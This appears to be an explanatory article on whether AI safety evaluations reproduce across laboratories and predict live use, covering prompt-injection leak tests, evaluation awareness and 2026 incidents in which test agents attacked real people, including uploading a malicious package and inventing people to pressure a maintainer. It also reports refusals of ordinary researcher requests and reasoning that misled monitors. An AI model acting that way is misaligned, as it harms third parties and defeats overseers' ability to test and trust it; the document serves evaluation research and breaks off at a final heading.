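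Half of the exercise dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, an agent opened a file that contained a hidden instruction to send out private data, much like the email test. Singapore ran all the main tests, giving two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages and running each task once per agent and language. The other institutes mostly translated tasks and labelled the agents' behaviour as a pass or a fail.

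This design can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of the people who labelled it. On 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, Model A's pass rate was 100% in Kiswahili according to Kenya's labels, but 31% in English and 23% in Japanese according to Japan's. The model may have resisted attacks better in Kiswahili, the Kenyan team may have applied the criteria differently, or translation may have broken the tools the attack relied on. Canada's team suspected that agents looked safer in Farsi because they were worse at following injected instructions and often failed to run the tools. If every institute had labelled the same English transcripts without seeing the others' labels, the exercise could have measured how much the labellers contributed to the differences in pass rates.

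Even in English, Model A's pass rate varies within the report, from 57.1% in Canada's chapter to 59.53% in South Korea's and 60% in France's. The chapters don't explain the differences, which may come from a trivial difference in labelling. Canada's figure corresponds to 89 passes in 156 tasks, and excluding seven tasks as impossible to classify would raise it to almost 60%. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators forced a pass or fail label where others readily chose "not applicable".

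Judge models added to the disagreement. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one judge model differed from the human labels in about 23% of cases on average and the other in about 28%. Some disagreements were about the scoring rule. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification, people recorded a fail, but some judge models recorded a pass because the agent hadn't finished.

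The other half of the exercise was better suited to comparing laboratories. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tasks on two openly available models, E and F. All three agreed on a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same basic tools. Each institute then varied some of these conditions.

The main results are broken down by model and benchmark, so they don't show how closely the three institutes agreed. The statistical analysis estimated the effects of temperature, token limits, tools and prompts but had no term for the institute. Adding one would have been easy and might have given the first estimate of between-laboratory variance for AI agents.

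The exercise did reveal problems that matter when writing a shared protocol. For example, agreeing on a temperature doesn't fully define how a model samples its text. Model F could choose only from the 64 most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller group already held 95% of the probability. Model E had no such limits. Model E's success rate fell at high temperatures while F's barely changed, and Seah and colleagues suspect these settings were the reason.

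Shared materials can also lead laboratories to agree on a wrong result. The instructions for one task gave the agent the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four out of ten attempts to fail, and another laboratory using the same task would have the same problem.

A mistake in the write-up can be just as misleading. The results section reports that Model E got worse as temperature rose, and the detailed data support this, since E's average score on one benchmark fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. But the key findings attribute the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error, so someone who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

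### Joint evaluations by the UK and US

The UK and US institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, have tested models together since 2024. In July 2026 they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment credits its tests to both institutes and gives one set of results. Sharing the work can save effort and bring more expertise to a test, but joint results don't show whether either institute would have reached the same figures alone.

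Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks that involve turning known software flaws into working attacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a second laboratory making ten attempts would have a 35% chance of seeing no successes. The average step reached is therefore a better basis for comparing laboratories' results than whether the model completed the attack.

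The institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot's planned release of its weights, and the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. An outside laboratory with the weights could repeat the ExploitBench result. Repeating the comparison with leading American models would be harder, because the institutes tested those models with safeguards turned off and the public versions have safeguards on.

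### An attempt to reproduce published results

Most published AI results are never retested. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 appeared to provide usable code and data, but only five of those provided enough to run. The researchers ran each of the five up to 30 times, within a budget of $500. They counted a published figure as reproducible if it fell within the range that covered 95% of their own results.

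| What the original study tested | Published figures within the range |
|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | 0 of 2 |
| Summarising code | None |
| Writing search patterns from descriptions | 5 of 26 |
| Detecting security flaws in code | About two-thirds |
| Extracting structure from system logs | 25 of 32 |

None of the five studies reproduced in full. Even in a perfectly reproducible study, about one published figure in 20 would fall outside the range, so the log study should have had one or two misses. It had seven, although some of the seven were very small. The result for detecting security flaws is weaker than it looks. In one set-up, the share of reported flaws that were real ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 runs, and a published figure can easily fall within a range that wide.

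The largest gap was in code translation. The original paper reported a success rate of 79.9% for translating Python programs, while the new runs gave between 45.6% and 55.3%. Some of the gap could come from the model version, which the researchers had to choose because the paper named only "GPT-4", or from the software environment, which they had to rebuild for the programming languages involved. The gap therefore can't simply be attributed to a change in the model. In the summarising study, a prompting method presented as an improvement did worse than the baseline in two of three programming languages, so the study's main conclusion held only in part.

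The most common obstacles had little to do with AI. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to use. Eight didn't name the model they used. Among the 18 more promising papers, missing files and unspecified versions of supporting software each affected six. Five depended on models that OpenAI had withdrawn, the only obstacle that Angermeir and colleagues considered specific to commercial models. About half of the papers with ACM's "reusable" badge no longer met the badge's requirements a year later.

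The study is good evidence that researchers keep poor records. It can't show how often a commercial model changes while its name stays the same, because too few of the papers named an exact version.

### Checking a model's identity

A dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13" identifies a model more precisely than "gpt-4o", which can later point to a newer version. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the outputs of a dated version. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to check this but had too few suitable studies.

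If a model's weights can be downloaded, two laboratories can make a stronger check by comparing cryptographic hashes of their copies. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes. These hashes cover only the weights, so both laboratories still need a record of the rest of the system.

If a company hosts an open model, a tester can check statistically whether it has substituted another one. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted local copy, many times each, and calculates some measure $D$ of how much the two sets of answers differ. For each prompt, the tester then shuffles the labels "host" and "local" among the answers and calculates $D$ again. If $B$ shuffles produce $b$ values at least as large as the original, the p-value is

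$p = \dfrac{b+1}{B+1}$

A small $p$ means the answers probably come from different distributions. This doesn't prove that the host swapped the model, because a hidden date or system prompt could have the same effect.

Passing the test also provides only limited reassurance. If the local copy answers "yes" to a control question 50% of the time and the hosted model 60%, the tester needs about 390 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise in the leak rate from 8% to 9% would take about 12,000 runs of each. A host could also recognise the control prompts and send only those to the genuine model, so testers should mix them with ordinary requests and change them often.

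Outside testers usually have no trusted copy of a closed model. Repeating control prompts may reveal a silent update, but it can't establish which version the provider was running at the start. A second laboratory that begins months later has even less evidence, unless the first shares its saved answers.

### What each level of access allows

The developer can solve much of this by giving both laboratories access to the same frozen version. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. They link these to the EU Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that involves. The levels combine access to the model with information about it, and both affect what a second tester can repeat:

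| Level | What the developer provides | What a second tester could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and answers, with minimal information | Attack success rates, if the first tester recorded the settings |
| AL2 | Limited access to internals, such as token probabilities, with substantial information | Also measurements of how close the model came to a different answer |
| AL3 | Full access to internals and the ability to retrain the model, with comprehensive information | Also attacks and analyses that depend on the model's internals |

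Token probabilities can save a tester many runs. The probability of a particular reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the tester can calculate it without waiting for the reply to appear. If the email assistant's decision depends on a single token, the 8% may be visible in one run. But an assistant can leak a key in many different wordings and over several steps, so the tester would still have to sample to find the overall rate.

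More access doesn't guarantee reproducibility. A laboratory that can only send queries to a frozen copy is better placed to reproduce a leak rate than one with full access to a model that changes every week. Charnock and colleagues recognise this and call for stable access, meaning continued access to a version after the developer releases newer ones. They also want evaluators to have more time. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to rerun a test if something goes wrong.

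Developers may limit access because token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and because an evaluator who can turn off safeguards could misuse the model or leak the method. Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements can manage most of these risks. But confidentiality agreements can also hinder replication if they prevent the first laboratory from telling the second what it did.

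The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, accepts that replication may require a nearly identical model and complete documentation, and that both are often hard to get. It reports that assessors usually repeat only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible use of a small budget, but it introduces a bias, because results that look alarming partly by chance will tend to look milder when repeated, while those that look reassuring by chance may never be retested. Replicating a few ordinary results chosen at random would help to correct this.

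Access also remains largely voluntary. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. If a developer gives access to only one laboratory, nobody else can check that laboratory's results before release.

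### Open tests, secret tests and AITE

Anyone can repeat a public test and look for faults such as the misnamed file, but its questions can end up in training data, just as published attacks can. A secret test avoids this for as long as it stays secret. But outsiders can't check its tasks or scoring, so they have to trust that the laboratory would have caught its own mistakes.

The US standards agency, NIST, has started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tries to keep tests secret while making results comparable. NIST (2026) set out the plan in July. Data owners give NIST datasets that it doesn't release, and developers volunteer their models. NIST tests the models on the same data with the same scoring and publishes the results with their uncertainty.

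One laboratory runs every AITE test. This should make comparisons between models fairer, because differences between laboratories can't affect them, but it also means AITE doesn't show whether another laboratory would get the same scores. If NIST's software cut off long answers, as a token limit did in the 2024 pilot, models that reason at length would do worse, and outsiders would struggle to find out why.

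NIST could reduce this problem by letting a second trusted laboratory use its own software to run some of the models on the sealed data. NIST could also publish each dataset after retiring the test. If it had released a hash of the dataset at the start, outsiders could confirm that the data hadn't changed, then rerun any models that were still available.

AITE is at an early stage. It launched with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. NIST warns that performance on these tasks may not carry over to new ones.

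None of the first tasks tests security, and a fixed dataset would suit only part of security testing. It could hold a secret collection of attack emails, but adaptive testing would need a running copy of the whole email assistant.

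## Systems that can recognise a test

Two laboratories can get the same leak rate for the email assistant, and the figure can still lack external validity because the assistant recognised the test. Suppose a clue in the test mailbox reveals the test, and the assistant guards secrets more carefully as a result. Every rerun contains the same clue and so produces the same misleadingly low rate. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test.

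Let $q$ be the share of runs in which the model treats its situation as a test, $r_1$ the leak rate in those runs and $r_0$ the leak rate in the rest. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the same in the laboratory and in live use, then

$\text{live rate} - \text{test rate} = (q_{\text{test}} - q_{\text{live}})(r_0 - r_1)$

Suppose the assistant treats 90% of laboratory runs and 5% of live runs as tests, and leaks in 1% of the runs it treats as tests and 8% of the others. The leak rate measured in the laboratory is then 1.7%, while the live rate is about 7.7%. The two rates would match if the assistant treated the same share of runs as tests in both settings, or if treating a run as a test didn't change how often it leaked. A test can also overstate the live rate, because a model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may be more willing to cause harm.

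A tester has to check separately whether the model can tell a test from live use, whether it mentions this in its output or reasoning, and whether its behaviour changes as a result, because a "yes" to one question doesn't answer the others.

### Whether a model can tell

Needham, Edkins and colleagues reported an early measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They put a finished transcript into a model's context and asked whether it came from an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) credits them with introducing the term "evaluation awareness" and showing that leading models could distinguish evaluation transcripts from ones that resembled live use. The method measures a model's ability to classify transcripts when asked, which the model may never use unprompted while it works.

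*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, and used the same method to check how realistic the test was. A second model played the user and simulated the tools' replies, using Petri, an open-source program for this purpose. Petri's standard version often produced implausible tools and replies, so the researchers copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

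For the check, the researchers collected real Claude Code sessions from their own institute, had a model summarise each one as a task, and ran those tasks through the simulation. Because both sets of sessions had the same tasks, a model could tell them apart only by flaws in the simulated surroundings. The researchers showed models one real and one simulated session in random order and asked which was the evaluation. Most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but each model judged simulated sessions it had produced itself, so differences in style may have affected the results.

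The sabotage scenarios did worse, and every model tested found them more like an evaluation than the real sessions, often because the stakes were unusually high. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness and distinguish it from awareness driven by the environment. In the email test, a hidden request for a key would prompt the task-driven kind, while a mailbox whose messages all arrived in the same second would prompt the environmental kind. A real attack would contain the hidden request too, so if live systems are given the same tasks, task-driven suspicion raises $q$ in both the test and live use and causes no error. But if nobody yet uses a model for the task in question, there are no live data to compare with the test.

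An AI system can also identify a laboratory from the laboratory's own computers. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

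### Whether it says so

Souly and colleagues also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test unprompted. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the early Opus 4.5. These figures include passing mentions, after which models often carried on as if the situation were real. The researchers found no mention of a test by GPT-5, but they couldn't read its reasoning and may have missed mentions there.

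Testing software can also hide a model's awareness that it is being tested. In Petri, the model running the test may rewind the conversation and try a new branch when the tested model voices suspicion. A tester who scores only the last branch therefore misses many of the branches where the model voiced suspicion, and the model may still have been suspicious in the last one without saying so. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate results for the last branch, any branch and the average over branches, and other laboratories using such software should do the same.

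The study found no confirmed sabotage. A judge model flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a sample of them and rejected every flag in it. The study didn't vary the models' awareness of being tested, so it can't show whether they behaved well because they suspected a test. It has better evidence on refusals. The two newer Claude models refused frequently, and Sonnet 4.5 also refused two real requests from the institute's own researchers, one of them a text-formatting job involving the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the refusals weren't confined to the simulation.

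When a model's output often mentions that it is being tested, the tester can end up with no usable result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model for this reason.

### Whether behaviour changes

To show that awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to alter the awareness and keep everything else the same. The simplest way is to tell the model whether it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with a model built for studying awareness that it doesn't put into words, and measures how often the model produces a particular marker in its output. A line in the system prompt announcing an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and a line denying one brought it close to zero. A line announcing deployment had a much weaker effect than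 the denial, perhaps because a deployed model can still face an evaluation. A tester who writes "you are deployed" may therefore not remove the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The effect is causal, but the model was made to show it, so its size is weak evidence about ordinary models.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that a model's compliance also depends on which kind of test it identifies. They sorted Qwen3-32B's remarks about being tested by whether they described a request as a test of instruction-following or of the model's boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after remarks about instruction-following than after remarks about boundaries. This is only a correlation, because a plainly harmful request could prompt both a remark about boundaries and a refusal. The researchers then inserted a remark at the start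 of the model's reasoning in runs that had contained none. Ten of the 11 remarks they tried shifted compliance in the predicted direction. If each remark had been equally likely to shift compliance either way, the chance of at least ten matching the prediction would be $12/2^{11}$, or 0.6%.

This is good evidence that the written remark affects the answer, at least in one model. It also undermines the common remedy of altering the model's internal activity to suppress awareness and then reporting how far the mentions fell. Two methods could each remove half the mentions and leave very different compliance rates, depending on which kind of mention they removed.

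*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that strengthening internal features of GPT-OSS-20b linked to sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, raised the model's evaluation awareness about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. This is a reason not to assume that a model is scheming because it seems to recognise a test. The experiment doesn't by itself show how evaluation awareness affects behaviour.

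A security laboratory could correct its figures by adding an obvious sign of testing to some runs. Suppose it runs the email test with and without the sign, which raises the share of suspicious runs from 10% to 60% and lowers the leak rate from 8% to 4%. Suspicion then lowers the leak rate by $4/0.5 = 8$ points, so the assistant leaks in 8.8% of unsuspicious runs and 0.8% of suspicious ones. If it were suspicious in 1% of live runs, the live leak rate would be about 8.7%.

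This calculation works only if the sign affects leaks through suspicion alone. It also requires a measure of suspicion, which doesn't always appear in a model's output. If only half of the assistant's suspicions appeared in its output in both sets of runs, the calculation would still give a leak rate of 8.8% for unsuspicious runs, but −7.2% for suspicious ones. Because a negative rate is impossible, the laboratory could at least tell that its count of suspicions was too low.

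### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents in a cyber test acted on the live internet, and one of them repeatedly referred to real people as part of the exercise. Evaluators usually worry about a different problem, that a model will recognise a test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models had to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

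| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The institute had enabled internet access and disabled the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. It hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

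Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5, or 21% (95% Wilson interval 11% to 35%). The interval is too narrow because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. When agents have internet access, resetting the test machine between runs doesn't remove what earlier agents left online.

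Like any verified attack, the case proves that such actions are possible in this configuration, but not how often they happen in ordinary use. Estimating that would require knowing how often ordinary sessions combine open internet access, missing filters and a nearly impossible hacking task, and how models behave in sessions that don't. The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8%, applies only to the institute's mix of models and settings. UK AISI also concludes that the behaviour was possible and new, but that its likelihood elsewhere is unknown.

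The institute knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. That is some reassurance, but its staff noticed the incident only because general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, an anonymity network. A company without such monitoring might have missed it.

### Telling the model that its target was real

If Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published in October, by replaying the run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. In long runs, the agent's software periodically replaces earlier text with a summary, and they added up to 16 clarifications to that summary. These stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected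 with the exercise, and that the agent was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, the same as with none. This count includes runs in which the model only prepared an attack. Since it never stopped, the earlier formula for clean runs applies, and the true rate of continuing could be as low as 89%. But when the researchers asked the model directly in separate runs, about four clarifications were enough for it to say more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

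The researchers chose the clarifications themselves, so this is causal evidence. The clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said about the target but did not change its attack rate. The result applies to a model already well into an attack, and a clarification before the start might have worked better. The replay was also a simulation, so the statement that the target was real was false, and a model that had detected this could reasonably have ignored it. Mythos 5's answers to the direct questions count against that explanation, though nobody can verify that they reflect what drove the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it too often treated the replay as simulated in its reasoning.

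The gap between answers and actions also depends on the question. Six of seven models frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. A tester who measures awareness by asking should therefore try more than one question and publish the exact wording.

### Models connected to the internet by mistake

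Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents, involving four Claude models and seven runs, in hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The tester's description of the test was therefore false, whereas UK AISI had opened the connection in its test on purpose. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it.

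Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from that run, one at a time and without the history. The copies classed 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of a real system, and had treated 72% as part of a simulation. The model could recognise the signs but rarely did so in context. A laboratory that tested awareness only with isolated excerpts would have badly misjudged how the model would read the same evidence after hours of work.

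Models' answers also varied with the supposed audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers to a standard question, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. Anthropic at first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have relied only on the models' own accounts.

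Anthropic then replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence. Adding stronger signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead with the upload in about 45% of runs, much as before, which matches UK AISI's replay. But a single line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original upload every time, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

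The position of the information may explain part of the difference between the two laboratories' results. UK AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work, while Anthropic put the decisive line in the latest tool output. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Reports should therefore state where and when a model was given information.

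The other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When asked during the attack, it said that the company was real in 89% of answers and that it had permission in 75%. Adding a record of the company's registration hardly changed how often the model touched the system (69% of runs before, 67% after). A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether the evidence pointed to permission, so a test that varied only realism would have found little or no effect.

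An internal research model was more sensitive to realism. It had broken into another company's system, then withdrawn when it recognised the company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model withdrew within ten turns in only 5.5% of runs. Starting its reasoning with a statement that the target was real raised this to 100%, and starting it with a statement that the internet was simulated lowered it to zero. The original withdrawal was therefore an unlikely outcome, and a report based on that transcript alone would have made the model look much more cautious than it was.

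The model's reasoning can also mislead the person or model scoring the run. In the PyPI incident, one of Anthropic's monitoring models flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A laboratory that uses a judge model should score a sample of transcripts with and without the reasoning and examine the runs where the verdicts differ.

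These incidents don't give a rate for ordinary use either. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, but that set left out the runs containing the fourth incident. It then ran a broader search of about 481 million and found nothing else as severe. Dividing the seven runs by either total wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because in most of those transcripts the model was never in a comparable position. The broader search does make it less likely that Anthropic's records contain many similar cases, provided that its scanning software would have recognised them.

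### Newer models and the same doubt

To find out whether the July attack was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, most of them several times. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, in none.

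The newer Anthropic models may be safer, but they were also far better at recognising the exercise as a test of alignment, meaning whether they stay within intended limits. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2% of runs, and named it in 45% of answers when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The comparison between models shows only a correlation, since they also differ in training, ability and much else. Opus 5.5 had 300 clean runs. By the earlier formula, its rate would be below 1% if the runs were independent, or below 3% if the three runs of each scenario always agreed. More runs would tighten that bound but would not show whether it holds when the model does not suspect a test.

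GPT-6 Astra's figure of 32% may instead overstate what it would do on a real network, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly described the tools' replies as fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour in such runs as important evidence. That seems right, because models in the real incidents also described live systems as simulated, and OpenAI has seen similar statements in its internal live traffic.

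Anthropic built its own simulated version of these incidents, which allows a rough comparison between two laboratories on four of the same models:

| Model | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: took a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Both laboratories rank Mythos 5 as the worst by a wide margin, but their results for the two newest models differ by a factor of 30 or more, which is too large to be due to chance. Part of the gap comes from what they counted. Anthropic treated faking an identity as severely harmful, and in UK AISI's runs Opus 4.8 faked an identity 27% of the time but attempted delivery only 8% of the time. Anthropic's scenarios also offered no permitted solution, and the model running them tried to provoke misbehaviour.

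Awareness of being tested may explain some of the remaining difference. In Anthropic's version, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only in runs where they stated that the environment was simulated. In UK AISI's version, the newer models often suspected an alignment test, and they generally did not attack when they suspected one. Each laboratory could run the other's scenarios and apply the other's definition of harm, which would at least separate the effect of the scenarios from the effect of the definition.

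## Laboratory forecasts compared with live use

Even if the email assistant never detects that it is being tested, it may leak more or less often in live use than in the laboratory. The most direct way to find out is to measure the same behaviour before and after release, counted by the same rule. OpenAI has done this for misbehaviour in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and academic researchers have tried published attacks on cars already on sale.

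### What changes after release

Testers choose inputs that are likely to provoke failures, while most of what users send is harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests built from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average live traffic. A live assistant also has years of stored mail and many connected services, which a test mailbox of invented messages can't fully reproduce.

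OpenAI ran many of the tests in that card without the safeguards that surround the model in live use, which should make the model look less safe than the product. Testers can't apply one correction factor to every model, because the effect of safeguards varies. In simulated office work, a standing instruction to get the user's approval before certain actions cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

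Filters can sometimes prevent a failure entirely. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, its earlier models misbehaved severely in connection with a set of very difficult hacking problems. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it believes, based on retrospective testing, that its live safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This is the developer's own judgement about a hypothetical situation.

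A laboratory can also test a version with better protections than the one the public gets. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a widely used language model that runs on people's own devices, where no server checks its answers. The audit used only the public interface and didn't dispute the vendor's results for its private configurations. The paper recommends testing the configuration that developers can deploy, which is good advice for security laboratories too.

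Live systems also keep changing. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI warns that its estimates describe one point in time, because user traffic and the company's own processing both change over time. Safeguards change too, and OpenAI says those on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those on previous models.

Attackers adapt too, so the live leak rate can rise even when the operator has changed nothing.

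### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a simple way for a developer to forecast how often a new model will misbehave:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
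3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have a judge model label each known kind of misbehaviour, using a fixed prompt. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's live replies and compare the two rates.

The OpenAI researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software, so most email assistants would fall outside it.

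The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The same judge scored the replies before and after release, so the forecasts predict how often the judge will flag a reply. If the judge misses half of all lies in both settings, the forecast rate can match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate. OpenAI had checked its judges for earlier system cards, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may be imperfect.

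The timing of the forecasts affects how far to trust them. The team registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered the main set on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until 21 April, so the team made the main forecasts without knowing the outcome. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

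### Predicting the direction of change

Before releasing a model, a developer first wants to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It is difficult to estimate live rates from scores on such prompts. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 6.7% of the hard prompts on sexual content, about 60 times its live rate for that category, and to 5.7% of those on hate, about 150 times its live rate. But if the score rises from one model to the next, the live rate might be expected to rise too.

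Both methods gave predictions for nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties. No model failed any of the prompts on extremism, so that test scored 0% every time and predicted no direction. Counting ties as misses is defensible, because a test that can't register a change is of little use for forecasting. But it means that one worn-out set of prompts caused half of the misses. Without the extremism cases, the comparison is much closer:

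| Cases counted | Simulation correct | Hard prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All cases | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| All cases, without extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Only four of the 13 cases with large changes come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. Forecasts from the simulation were right in all four, and forecasts from the hard prompts were right in two. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

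The simulation also forecasts how often each behaviour will occur. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

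The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's live rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

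### Forecasts that failed

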